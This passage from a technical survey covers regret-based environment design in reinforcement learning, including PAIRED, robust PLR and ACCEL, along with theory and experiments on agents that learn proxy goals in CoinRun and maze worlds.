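Researchers still use designers that minimise return. In *COvolve* (2026), a language model proposes several changes to a level, and the procedure keeps the version on which the current mixture of policies has the lowest expected return. But *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes regret as the default objective for methods that train a single agent.

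The three rules can also select different policies. In one of Dennis and colleagues' examples, policy A earns 0 in both of two levels, while policy B earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximin selects A because its worst result is 0, compared with −1 for B. Minimax regret selects B because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for A.

Their other example has five levels. Policy A earns 75 in all of them, which counts as success. Each of five other policies fails with 0 in a different level and earns 100 in the other four. A averages 75 across the levels and the others average 80, so uniform sampling favours a policy that sometimes fails. Changing the fixed weights on the levels doesn't help A, because some other policy always averages at least 80. A is the minimax-regret policy because its largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each of the others.

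This example assumes that the agent must commit to one of the six policies. An agent that picked one of the other five at random before each episode would average 80 in every level. Its regret would be only 20, but it would fail a fifth of the time.

Dennis and colleagues prove that, in tasks with a clear line between success and failure, a minimax-regret policy succeeds in every level where success is possible, provided some policy can do so. Let $C$ be the gap between the worst successful return and the best failing one, and suppose that returns vary by less than $C$ among successes and by less than $C$ among failures. A policy that succeeds in every solvable level then has regret below $C$ in all levels, while a policy that fails in a solvable level has regret of at least $C$ there.

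Their own maze reward doesn't meet this condition. An agent that reaches the goal at step $M$ of an episode lasting at most $T$ steps earns $1-0.9M/T$, and one that never arrives earns 0. Successes earn from 0.1 to almost 1, so the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. Under minimax regret, a policy that fails in one long maze could then rank above one that always succeeds but wastes a lot of time in a short maze.

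### PAIRED: two agents and a generator

The best possible return in a level is usually unknown. PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, uses a second agent to estimate it. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to train, the antagonist is its rival, and a third network generates the levels. Training repeats these steps:

1. The generator builds a level. In the maze experiments it places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks one at a time.
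2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the generator and the antagonist to raise this estimate, and the protagonist to lower it.

The generator gets no reward for an impossible level, because both agents fail it. If agents get more reward for solving levels faster, the generator gets the most reward for the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. Once the protagonist learns to solve such levels, the generator has to make harder ones.

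Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes they had never seen. PAIRED agents solved 40% of trials in a maze called Labyrinth and 18% in a harder one called Maze. Agents trained against a return-minimising adversary solved 10% and 0%, and agents trained with domain randomization solved neither maze in any trial. Each method had only five training runs, with ten trials per run, but the results did much to establish regret as a way of choosing levels.

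The generator turned out to be PAIRED's weak point. It receives a reward only after a long series of placements, which makes it hard to learn which placements helped. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, also found that the generator could exploit accidental differences between the two agents. In a car-racing task, it produced tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The protagonist, trained on these tracks, learned policies that did badly even on simple tracks, and the generated tracks became simpler over time.

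*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to language models. One model serves as both designer and agent. As designer, it writes a training environment as a computer program, along with a hint. The algorithm estimates regret as the agent's average return with the hint minus its average return without it, so the agent with the hint takes the antagonist's place. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the method scored an average of 5.3 points higher than the best fixed-environment baseline across eight benchmarks not used in training. This gain cannot be attributed to regret alone, because regret supplied only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depended on whether the agent's success rate was close to one half.

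### Robust PLR: random levels, kept if regret is high

Prioritized level replay (PLR) needs no learned generator. It draws levels at random, stores the most useful ones in a buffer and returns to them. The original version trained the agent on both new and stored levels, and it scored levels by how badly the agent had predicted its own return. Jiang and colleagues changed the score to an estimate of regret and stopped training on the new levels. Their version, robust PLR, works as follows:

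1. Decide at random whether to try a new level or replay a stored one.
2. For a new level, let the agent play without learning from it. Estimate the agent's regret, and store the level if its estimate is among the highest.
3. For a replay, choose a stored level, favouring high regret. Let the agent play, update its policy and revise the estimate.

It may seem wasteful to let the agent play the new levels and learn nothing from them. But training on random levels pulls the policy towards a good average return, at the expense of its worst-case regret. Jiang and colleagues calculate how far this pull could go. If a share $p$ of training comes from a regret-maximising source and the rest from random levels, then at equilibrium the policy's worst-case regret is within

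$$2(B^+-B^-)(1-p)$$

of the best possible, where $B^-$ and $B^+$ are the lowest and highest possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and an even split, the bound is 1, which allows any regret at all. When all the training comes from the regret-maximising source, the bound is zero.

On the racing task, robust PLR did better than the original PLR on 20 copies of Formula One tracks, although it made half as many updates to the policy. In mazes, both versions needed well under 250 million training steps to beat a PAIRED agent trained for 3 billion. Random search with a good rule for which levels to keep worked better than a learned generator. Jiang and colleagues warn that random search may not work as well in more complex design spaces, where useful levels could be too rare to find by chance.

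### ACCEL: editing the levels worth keeping

In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduce ACCEL to get around this limit. ACCEL keeps the steps of robust PLR and, after each replay, makes a few random edits to the replayed level, such as adding a wall or moving the goal. The agent plays the edited level without learning from it, and the level enters the buffer if its estimated regret is high enough. In the maze experiments, ACCEL starts from empty rooms, and the levels grow more complicated as the edits build up.

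ACCEL works best if regret changes smoothly, so that a small edit to a high-regret level usually gives another. This is plausible if a mouse runs to the corner and the cheese is already somewhere else, because adding a wall doesn't move the cheese and the edited level will usually still expose the mistake. But the first edit that moves the cheese out of the corner can raise regret from zero to nearly its maximum in one step. Nothing about the earlier levels shows that such an edit is near, so ACCEL has to find it by chance.

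ACCEL agents solved 53% of trials in mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, far larger than their training levels. PLR agents solved 25%, and the other methods failed. On a two-legged walking task with eight free parameters, ACCEL reached about 75% of the best possible performance, almost three times PLR's score. In a version with five free parameters, ACCEL solved 12% of trials on a held-out set of extremely difficult terrain, and PLR solved 1%. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) still used ACCEL as its state-of-the-art baseline.

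The maze results for all three methods measure capability. The maze design did not tie the goal to one place during training, so training did not favor a proxy such as "go to the corner".

### What the equilibrium guarantee covers

The theoretical case for these methods rests on *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. For PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax regret policy if all three networks are at equilibrium and the generator and antagonist are making their best joint response to the protagonist. The proof treats the generator and antagonist as a single player whose interests are exactly opposite to the protagonist's, so the minimax theorem applies.

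The condition about the joint response matters because, without it, the protagonist can learn the wrong goal at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the protagonist and the antagonist both run to the corner, and the generator always puts the cheese there. Neither agent can improve in those levels. Moving the cheese wouldn't help the generator either, because both agents would miss it and the estimated regret would stay at zero. The joint condition rules out this equilibrium because the generator and antagonist could gain by changing together, with the generator moving the cheese and the antagonist going after it.

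Without that condition, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level, which is a weak guarantee if both have the same fault.

Robust PLR has a similar guarantee at equilibrium, and ACCEL inherits it. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states that, under the right reward conditions, a student at equilibrium can solve every solvable level. Jiang and colleagues say explicitly that their theory doesn't show that training will reach equilibrium.

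In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue that PAIRED probably won't reach equilibrium. PAIRED's proof describes a game in which the agent picks from a finite list of deterministic policies, but in practice training adjusts the parameters of the agent's and generator's neural networks. The resulting objective is neither convex in the agent's parameters nor concave in the generator's, so the minimax theorem doesn't apply and training is often unstable.

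They replace the generator with a set of probabilities $y_i$ over a fixed, finite list of levels $\theta_i$. The agent, with parameters $x$, and the adversary then play

$$\min_x\ \max_y\ \sum_i y_i\,\mathrm{Regret}(\pi_x;\theta_i)+\alpha\,\mathcal H(y).$$

The entropy $\mathcal H(y)$ is larger when the probabilities are more evenly spread, and $\alpha>0$ sets the weight of the entropy term. This term gives the adversary a single best response to each policy and stops it from putting all the probability on one level. If the adversary learns much faster than the agent, and some technical conditions hold, the method is guaranteed to converge in a limited sense. For any chosen tolerance $\epsilon$, it finds a policy at some point in training where the slope of the worst-case objective is smaller than $\epsilon$. The number of updates needed grows at most in proportion to $1/\epsilon^4$.

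This was the field's first convergence guarantee, but it is much weaker than a guarantee of reaching a minimax regret policy. A nearly flat slope means small changes to the policy would barely help, though a very different policy might still be far better. The guarantee also applies to the best policy found during training, which may not be the last one.

The proof also requires a fixed list of levels. An adversary that shifts probability among fixed levels does almost the same thing as group reweighting for classifiers. Monette and colleagues usually let the list change in their experiments, because random levels are often useless, but their theorem doesn't cover that version. No result on PAIRED, robust PLR or ACCEL shows that training will reach equilibrium when new levels keep being added.

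More recent experiments suggest that the agent can also be the obstacle. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, ran PLR on a collection of simulated physics tasks. When they extended training on the simplest tasks from two to five billion steps, the agent's return fell and its network parameters kept growing. When they limited the size of the parameters and changed how the network learned to predict returns, but kept the same rule for choosing levels, the agent improved until the end of training.

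On the most complex tasks, PLR kept giving high priority to levels the agent rarely solved. Obando-Ceron and colleagues suggest that an agent may lose the ability to learn from the levels PLR selects. Even with a good rule for picking levels, more training may not bring the policy closer to minimax regret.

### Building environments instead of reweighting them

PAIRED, PLR and ACCEL can add new levels to the training data, which group reweighting cannot do. Generating new training data is easier for agents than for classifiers because a simulator calculates the reward in a new maze automatically, while someone who generates a new photograph still has to make sure that its label is right.

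New levels also bring new experience. Obando-Ceron and colleagues describe the training data at stage $k$ as

$$d_k(s,a)=\mathbb E_{\theta\sim p_k}\big[d_\theta^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big],$$

where $p_k$ is the current distribution over levels and $d_\theta^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is how often the current policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ in level $\theta$. Reweighting a classifier's data changes only the equivalent of $p_k$, and the examples stay the same. With an adaptive curriculum, both parts change. The weights on a fixed dataset can lose their influence once a large network fits every example, but a new maze can put the mouse in situations that it has not yet learned to handle.

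Third, these methods use regret, whereas group reweighting uses loss. Regret excludes the error that no classifier could avoid. Robust learning also excludes this error if its baseline for each environment is the lowest achievable error.

The coloured-digit example shows which of these differences matters most for removing a cue. Suppose an adversary can build environments in which colour agrees with the label anywhere from 10% to 90% of the time, while shape agrees with it 75% of the time in every environment. When colour agrees 10% of the time, a classifier can be right 90% of the time by predicting the opposite of the label that colour indicates. The best achievable accuracy is therefore 90% at both ends of the range.

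| Colour agrees with label | Best possible accuracy | Regret of following colour | Regret of following shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.15 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.15 |

If we consider only the two original training environments (the 80% and 90% rows), colour has no regret in either, so it is the minimax-regret choice. Over the full range, the minimax-regret choice is shape, because its worst regret is 0.15, compared with 0.80 for colour.

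The gain comes from the range of environments that the adversary can build, not from using regret instead of loss. Across the full range, an adversary that looked only for the highest error would also favour shape, because colour's worst accuracy is 10% and shape's is 75%.

Minimax regret removes all reliance on colour only if the adversary's range is wide enough. Suppose the adversary could lower colour's agreement only to 50%. Following shape alone would still beat following colour alone, with a worst regret of 0.15 against 0.25, but following shape five-eighths of the time and colour the rest would reduce the worst regret to about 0.09. Minimax regret would therefore keep some reliance on colour. When the range extends down to 10%, any reliance on colour raises the worst regret above 0.15, so following shape alone is best.

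This works only if the designer has made colour, or something that changes its relation to the label, a free parameter. If the adversary could vary only the thickness of the digits, a classifier that follows colour might never show any regret, however long the search went on. Jiang and colleagues similarly warn that their methods for training agents can't be expected to produce a robust policy if the levels the free parameters allow are too different from those the agent will face.

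## Rare counterexamples: average return against worst-case regret

The maze results for PAIRED, PLR and ACCEL show how well agents find their way, but not what goal they are pursuing. Langosco and colleagues studied agents' goals in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else is worth any. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

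After 200 million steps of training, the agent reliably reached the coin. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agent had trained on 100,000 levels with different layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent miss it far less often, and doing so in a larger share of levels helped more.

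It is hard to say in general how much variety of this kind an agent needs. Langosco and colleagues started with a maze where the cheese was always in the upper-right corner, then let it appear anywhere in a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In their own version of CoinRun, however, Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

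### Levels that separate two goals

The CoinRun result does not show what happens when fewer than 2% of levels expose the proxy, or whether a different training objective would work better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study both questions, starting with a precise definition of a distinguishing level.

Let $R$ be the intended goal, $\tilde R$ the proxy goal, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ the return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ when $R$ supplies the rewards. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

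$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return under $R$. Every level belongs to one class or the other when $C=0$, but a larger $C$ leaves some levels in neither, because policies that are best for the proxy can lose some return under $R$ there, but never more than $C$.

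Suppose walls seal off the corner of a maze but not the cheese. No policy can reach the corner, so all policies are equally good for the proxy, including one that avoids the cheese. Because the definition requires only "at least one" such policy, the level counts as distinguishing, even though a particular corner-seeking mouse might still run into the cheese. If walls seal off the cheese instead, every policy earns zero and the level is non-distinguishing, wherever the cheese lies.

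Abdel Sadek and colleagues then describe a shift in which the share of C-distinguishing levels rises from $\alpha$ in training to $\beta$ in deployment. The remaining levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1, so that the agent rarely meets a counterexample in training but meets one in almost every deployment level.

### What near-optimal training allows

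Training never finds the exact optimum, so the theorems concern policies within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of it. Returns range from 0 to 1.

**Theorem 1 (average return).** If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training, is optimal for the *proxy* in deployment, and satisfies

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})<\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})-\beta C,$$

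where $\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}$ is the distribution of levels in deployment.

To prove this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues construct such a policy. It pursues the proxy everywhere, in a way that loses more than $C$ in each distinguishing level and nothing in the other levels. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training, and the policy loses at most 1 in each, so its average training loss is at most $\alpha$ and therefore at most $\varepsilon$. In deployment, it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of the levels.

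**Theorem 2 (worst-case regret).** If a policy's largest regret over all levels is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable, then

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})\ge\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})-\varepsilon.$$

This holds because the policy's observations identify the level it is in. A single policy can then combine the best behaviour for each level and have no regret anywhere, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore on average over any mixture of levels. This bound does not depend on $\alpha$ or the proxy.

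Conversely, if a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every possible distribution over levels, its worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum.

To see the difference between the objectives, suppose $\alpha$ is 1%. In 99 of every 100 training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner. In the other maze, the cheese is right next to the mouse, which could collect it in one step for a return of 1. A corner-seeking mouse runs the other way and gets 0.

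| Policy | Shortfall in average return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 0.01 | 1 |
| Go to the cheese | 0 | 0 |

Training may produce either mouse if it stops within 0.01 of the best average return, but it can't produce the corner-seeking one if it stops within 0.01 of the smallest worst-case regret.

But getting within 0.01 of optimal is much harder for worst-case regret than for average return. A policy with regret of at most 0.01 in every level also has average regret of at most 0.01, but the corner-seeking mouse shows that the reverse is false. Theorem 2 therefore makes a much stronger assumption, that training has already succeeded in the levels where success was in doubt. It shows that low worst-case regret is a good target, but not that training will reach it.

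An adversary can make the target easier to reach by changing which levels the agent trains on. If half of the levels it selects are distinguishing, the corner-seeking mouse loses an average of 0.5 per level instead of 0.01, and ordinary reinforcement learning is much more likely to correct the larger loss. If the adversary is imperfect but always finds levels whose regret is within $\eta$ of the worst, the guarantee weakens only from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+\eta$.

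Theorem 1 is also limited because it shows only that a misgeneralizing policy can count as acceptable. The acceptable policy that training finds depends on how easily the network can learn each one.

### Domain randomization in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three kinds of maze, based on earlier ones by Langosco and colleagues.

| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level |
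|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In the last world, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening one uses up a key. When keys are scarce, collecting all of them is close to the best policy. When there are ten keys for three chests, collecting them all wastes time. The split between the two kinds of level is only approximate in this world, because the time lost collecting extra keys depends on where they lie.

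The researchers varied $\alpha$ from 0.00001 to 0.1, and also tried 0 and 1 for comparison. They trained agents for 200 million steps, or 400 million in keys and chests, and tested them on levels from the distinguishing generator.

Under domain randomization, agents in the corner and keys worlds pursued the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training, compared with about 1% in the dish world. The failures came from the agents' goals rather than their skill, since they did well in the usual levels and scored high under the proxy when their true return on distinguishing levels was low.

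With the paper's settings, 200 million steps cover about 1.6 million random mazes. At $\alpha=1\%$, the cheese was away from the corner in roughly 15,600 of them. The mouse therefore had enough examples to learn from, but it still learned to go to the corner, because this mistake lowered its average return too little for training to correct it.

CoinRun needed only 2%, perhaps because a character running to the right often passes close to a displaced coin and sometimes picks it up by accident. Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent that could not see the coin would pick it up, and used that rate as their baseline for complete failure. A mouse on its way to a corner may be less likely to find cheese elsewhere in the maze by accident.

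Longer training helped a little, as Theorem 1 would suggest, since more training should reduce $\varepsilon$. In the dish world with $\alpha=0.1\%$, domain randomization gradually stopped producing dish-seeking agents after the first 200 million steps. The improvement was smaller at lower values of $\alpha$. Even after 1.5 billion steps, domain randomization did not match what most regret-based methods had achieved in 200 million.

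### Which wrong goal, and how firmly held

In the dish world, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also varied how easily the agent could learn the proxy. The mouse sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing. The cheese has one grid, while the dish has six identical ones in the main experiments, which makes it more prominent. When the researchers gave the dish only one grid, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small $\alpha$. Extra grids made domain randomization much more vulnerable but had little effect on the regret-based methods. Whether an agent learns the proxy therefore does not depend only on the share of counterexamples.

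It is also hard to predict which features an agent will prefer. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained mouse-like agents to seek an object of a given colour and shape, then let them choose between pairs of objects in 276 unfamiliar combinations. The choices were consistent enough that giving each object a single score correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in an agent trained to reach a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

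Brown and Young also trained agents on two goals in succession. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued the new feature less than it would have otherwise. This could be a problem for a curriculum that finds its first distinguishing level late, when the mouse has already learned to seek the corner.

The comparison is imperfect because the second-stage mazes in the runs behind these results contained only the new goal object, so the agent lost no reward by keeping an old preference. In a distinguishing level, an agent that prefers the corner does lose reward.

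### How much regret-based selection helped

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomization with robust PLR and ACCEL, running the latter two with each of two estimates of regret. The *max-latest* estimate is the agent's highest return so far in a level minus its latest average return there. The *oracle-latest* estimate replaces the highest return so far with the true maximum, which they computed from shortest paths. In keys and chests, this required checking 21,600 possible orders of collection for each level. The true maximum is rarely available outside small test worlds, so the oracle-latest results show what better regret estimates might achieve.

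In the corner world, all four combinations produced cheese-seeking agents at $\alpha=1\%$, and some did so at lower values of $\alpha$. As the theory suggests, the adversary chose distinguishing levels more often than random sampling would have, except in keys and chests with the max-latest estimate.

ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three worlds at every positive share tested. At the lowest share, 0.001%, only about 16 of 1.6 million random mazes would be distinguishing. So few were enough for ACCEL because it makes edited copies of the high-regret mazes it finds. Robust PLR with the max-latest estimate was the least robust of the four.

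The regret-based methods had the advantage of more computing time. All methods used the same number of steps to update the policy, but the regret-based ones also had the agent play levels without learning from them, and they took about twice as long in the first two worlds. The 1.5-billion-step runs, which gave domain randomization more than seven times its usual training, suggest that the extra time does not explain the difference. However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues made that comparison only in the dish world, with three training runs per setting.

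Choosing hard levels is not enough by itself. The researchers also tried adversaries that looked for levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret, and the resulting agents did badly even in the usual levels. In the corner world, about 80% of the mazes in the adversary's buffer had no path to the cheese for most values of $\alpha$, compared with about 18% of the usual random mazes.

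### Where the regret-based methods failed

Although $\alpha$ does not appear in Theorem 2, it had a large effect in practice. As distinguishing levels became rarer, the adversaries selected fewer of them, and each method produced agents with the wrong goal once the share of these levels was low enough. ACCEL with the oracle did so only when the share was zero.

Robust PLR can only replay levels that random sampling has produced. If $\alpha$ is zero, a corner-seeking mouse has no regret in any level the adversary can find, although its regret would be close to 1 in some possible mazes. The theorem's $\eta$ is then close to 1, which makes the guarantee worthless.

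ACCEL had the same problem in the main experiments because its edits could add or remove walls and move the mouse, but could not move the cheese. It could make many copies of a distinguishing level but could not create the first one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried other kinds of edit:

- When each round of edits ended by moving the cheese to a random place, ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even at $\alpha=0$, with either estimate of regret.
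- When each round ended by moving the cheese to a random place with probability $\alpha$ and back to the corner otherwise, ACCEL did worse than in the main experiments. It kept turning its distinguishing levels back into ordinary ones.

To choose the first kind of edit, the designer has to realise that the cheese's position is worth varying, but does not have to suspect the corner in particular.

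In another experiment, the cheese in distinguishing levels was always within a small square around the corner, while in the test levels it could be anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization did badly for every size of square, but the regret-based methods sometimes learned to find the cheese throughout the maze.

An agent could have a good average on the test levels and still fail on some of them. The researchers took one maze and moved the cheese to each of 122 positions, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point the same. Agents trained with the more advanced methods handled more positions, but some agents still had blind spots, meaning cheese positions where they did badly. An agent with a blind spot has high worst-case regret, however well it does elsewhere.

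The clearest failure came in keys and chests, where domain randomization beat ACCEL with the max-latest estimate. That estimate relies on the agent having done well in a level at least once. With only three chests in the maze, a key-collecting mouse seldom gets a high return by luck. For illustration, suppose the best possible return is 2.8, the mouse's best so far is 1.1, and its latest average is 1.0. Its true regret is 1.8, but the estimate is 0.1. A typical level in which the mouse's returns merely fluctuate could easily get a higher estimate.

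ACCEL's performance fell more than robust PLR's, apparently because ACCEL also copied the levels that the estimate wrongly favoured. When it used the true maximum, it did well in the same world. Editing levels therefore helps the adversary only if its regret estimates are good enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest two ways to improve the estimates. One is to train a second agent to find out what return is possible, as PAIRED does. The other is to use the predictions of the agent's own *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training.

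The CoinRun experiments give a reason to be careful with the critic. Langosco and colleagues found that its predictions were high near the end of the level and hardly changed when they removed the coin, so it would give poor estimates of what an agent could earn by going to a displaced coin. The critic also relied on a different proxy from the part of the network that chose the moves. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the character walked through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place where the critic's predictions were highest.

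### A better cue and a rare counterexample

The failures on the coloured digits and in the corner maze have different causes, although they look alike. Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately made colour the better predictor in training, so further training would not make a classifier stop relying on it.

In the maze, going to the cheese is the best policy for the training mixture whenever $\alpha$ is above zero, because a mouse that can see the cheese can collect it wherever any policy could. It never has to give up return in one level to gain it in another. The corner-seeking policy persists only because training stops short of the optimum, and counterexamples are so rare that the remaining loss is small.

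The thresholds in the two cases are close in value but have different causes. Pooled training would drop colour once images from the reversed environment exceeded about 13% of the data, and domain randomization dropped the corner at about 10%. The 13% follows from how often shape and colour match the label, so more training does not change it, whereas the 10% depends on the training procedure. In the dish world, longer training lowered the corresponding threshold from about 1% to about 0.1%.

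The two cases also need different remedies. If the mixture contains even a few distinguishing mazes, an adversary can select more of them. For the digits, reweighting the two original environments doesn't help, so the designer has to add one where colour fails to predict the label.

Classifiers, like agents, can suffer from rare counterexamples. In the Waterbirds images, the bird fully determines the label, yet a classifier may rely on the background because few pictures show waterbirds on land. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies this situation using tasks in which the reliable feature always predicts the label and a simple boundary separates the classes. Classifiers trained on the pooled data still relied on the misleading cue.

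They identify two causes. One is geometric: the positions of the training points can make even the widest-gap boundary depend on the cue. The other is statistical and comes from how gradient descent behaves when counterexamples are a minority. Their simplest example is small enough to solve exactly. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The shape feature always equals $y$, while the background feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. A linear classifier gives them weights $w_s$ and $w_b$. With an exponential loss and very small gradient steps from zero, the weights after training time $t$ are

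$$w_s=\tfrac12\big[\ln(1+2pt)+\ln(1+2(1-p)t)\big],\qquad w_b=\tfrac12\big[\ln(1+2pt)-\ln(1+2(1-p)t)\big].$$

If 1% of the examples are counterexamples, $p$ is 0.99 and the weights develop as follows.

| Training time $t$ | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Background relative to shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.65 | 1.96 | 0.74 |
| 5,000 | 6.91 | 2.29 | 0.33 |
| 500,000 | 11.51 | 2.30 | 0.20 |

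The classifier gets every training example right throughout. But at $t=50$, it would misclassify a counterexample whose background feature was about 1.4 times as strong as in training. Training a hundred times longer cuts the relative weight on the background by more than half, and another hundredfold increase helps less. The background weight never returns to zero. It becomes less important only because the weight on shape keeps growing, very slowly.

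If half of the examples are counterexamples, $p$ is 0.5 and the background weight is zero from the start, whereas longer training on a less balanced mixture reduces the weight only slowly. An adversary that selects distinguishing mazes similarly makes the mixture more balanced, although a mouse's network is far more complicated than this classifier.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee is useful only if the designer can include distinguishing levels in training and reward the agent correctly in them. Including them is most plausible when there is a good simulator. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, no choice among them can penalise the proxy. For that case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention an alternative in which the agent learns to recognise unfamiliar situations and ask an expert for help. Designers may also specify the reward badly in unusual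 situations, which are the ones a regret-maximising adversary searches for.

Theorem 2 also covers only deployment levels that the free parameters can describe.

The mouse must also be able to see the whole level. Suppose it saw the cheese so poorly that its best guess was right only 75% of the time, while the cheese was in the corner in 99% of training levels. Even a policy that exactly maximised average return would then go to the corner, and the maze would resemble the coloured digits.

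Hidden information also weakens the regret guarantee. Suppose two levels each have two identical doors, with cheese behind the left door in one level and the right door in the other, and the mouse can open only one door. A mouse that chooses at random has an expected regret of 0.5 in both levels, and any other policy does worse in one of them. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is therefore at least 0.5. If it is exactly 0.5, a policy can have regret of up to 0.5 in every other level and still be minimax-regret optimal. Under such a policy, the mouse could run to the wrong corner half the time even in fully visible mazes.

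For such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker version of Theorem 2, in which the shortfall can be as large as $\varepsilon+g$ instead of $\varepsilon$. The term $g$ is the smallest achievable worst-case regret minus the smallest average regret achievable on the deployment levels. With the two doors in the training set and only visible mazes in deployment, $g$ is 0.5.

According to *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024), once the agent has reached the lowest possible bound on its regret, the adversary samples only levels where regret can't fall further, and learning stagnates. In the example, the mouse would keep practising on the two doors while its mistakes in the visible mazes went uncorrected. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, similar to the one Beukman and colleagues propose, that would keep reducing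 regret in the other levels after the worst case has reached its limit.

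## How the scoring rule decides which failures are trained on

Exact regret is rarely available, so PLR and ACCEL rank levels by a substitute score. The agent then trains on the failures that score highly, which may not include those caused by a wrong goal.

### Four substitutes for regret

The two most common substitutes rely on the agent's critic, whose prediction $V(o_t)$ is the return the agent should collect from observation $o_t$ onwards. *Positive value loss* (PVL) measures how often, and by how much, the agent does better than its critic predicted:

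$$\mathrm{PVL}=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\ 0\Big),\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(o_{t+1})-V(o_t).$$

Each $\delta_t$ is the surprise at one step, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later surprises get. The maximum discards outcomes that are worse than expected. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues point out in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that this is an odd way to estimate regret, because an agent on a hard level is more likely to do worse than expected than to do better.

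*Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) compares the critic's predictions with the highest return $R_{\max}$ that the agent has ever achieved in the level:

$$\mathrm{MaxMC}=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max}-V(o_t)\big).$$

The max-latest estimate in the cheese mazes is a close relative. It uses the agent's latest average return in place of the critic.

*Learnability* does not use a critic and is defined for levels that end in success or failure. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the score is $p(1-p)$. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) justifies this score by interpreting $p$ as the chance of a rewarding experience and $1-p$ as the room left for improvement. The score is also the variance of the outcome, so it is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time.

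The newest of the four is *maximised negative advantage* (MNA), from Mead and colleagues. Suppose a mouse in a deterministic maze starts on a square that the critic values at 0.5, reaches a square valued at 0.8, then wanders off and gets no reward. If the critic is accurate and we ignore discounting, a better policy could walk to the second square and collect 0.8 from there, so regret in this maze is at least 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

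To turn this into a score, let $J_t^{(j)}$ be the reward collected in the $j$ steps after step $t$ plus the critic's value for the state reached:

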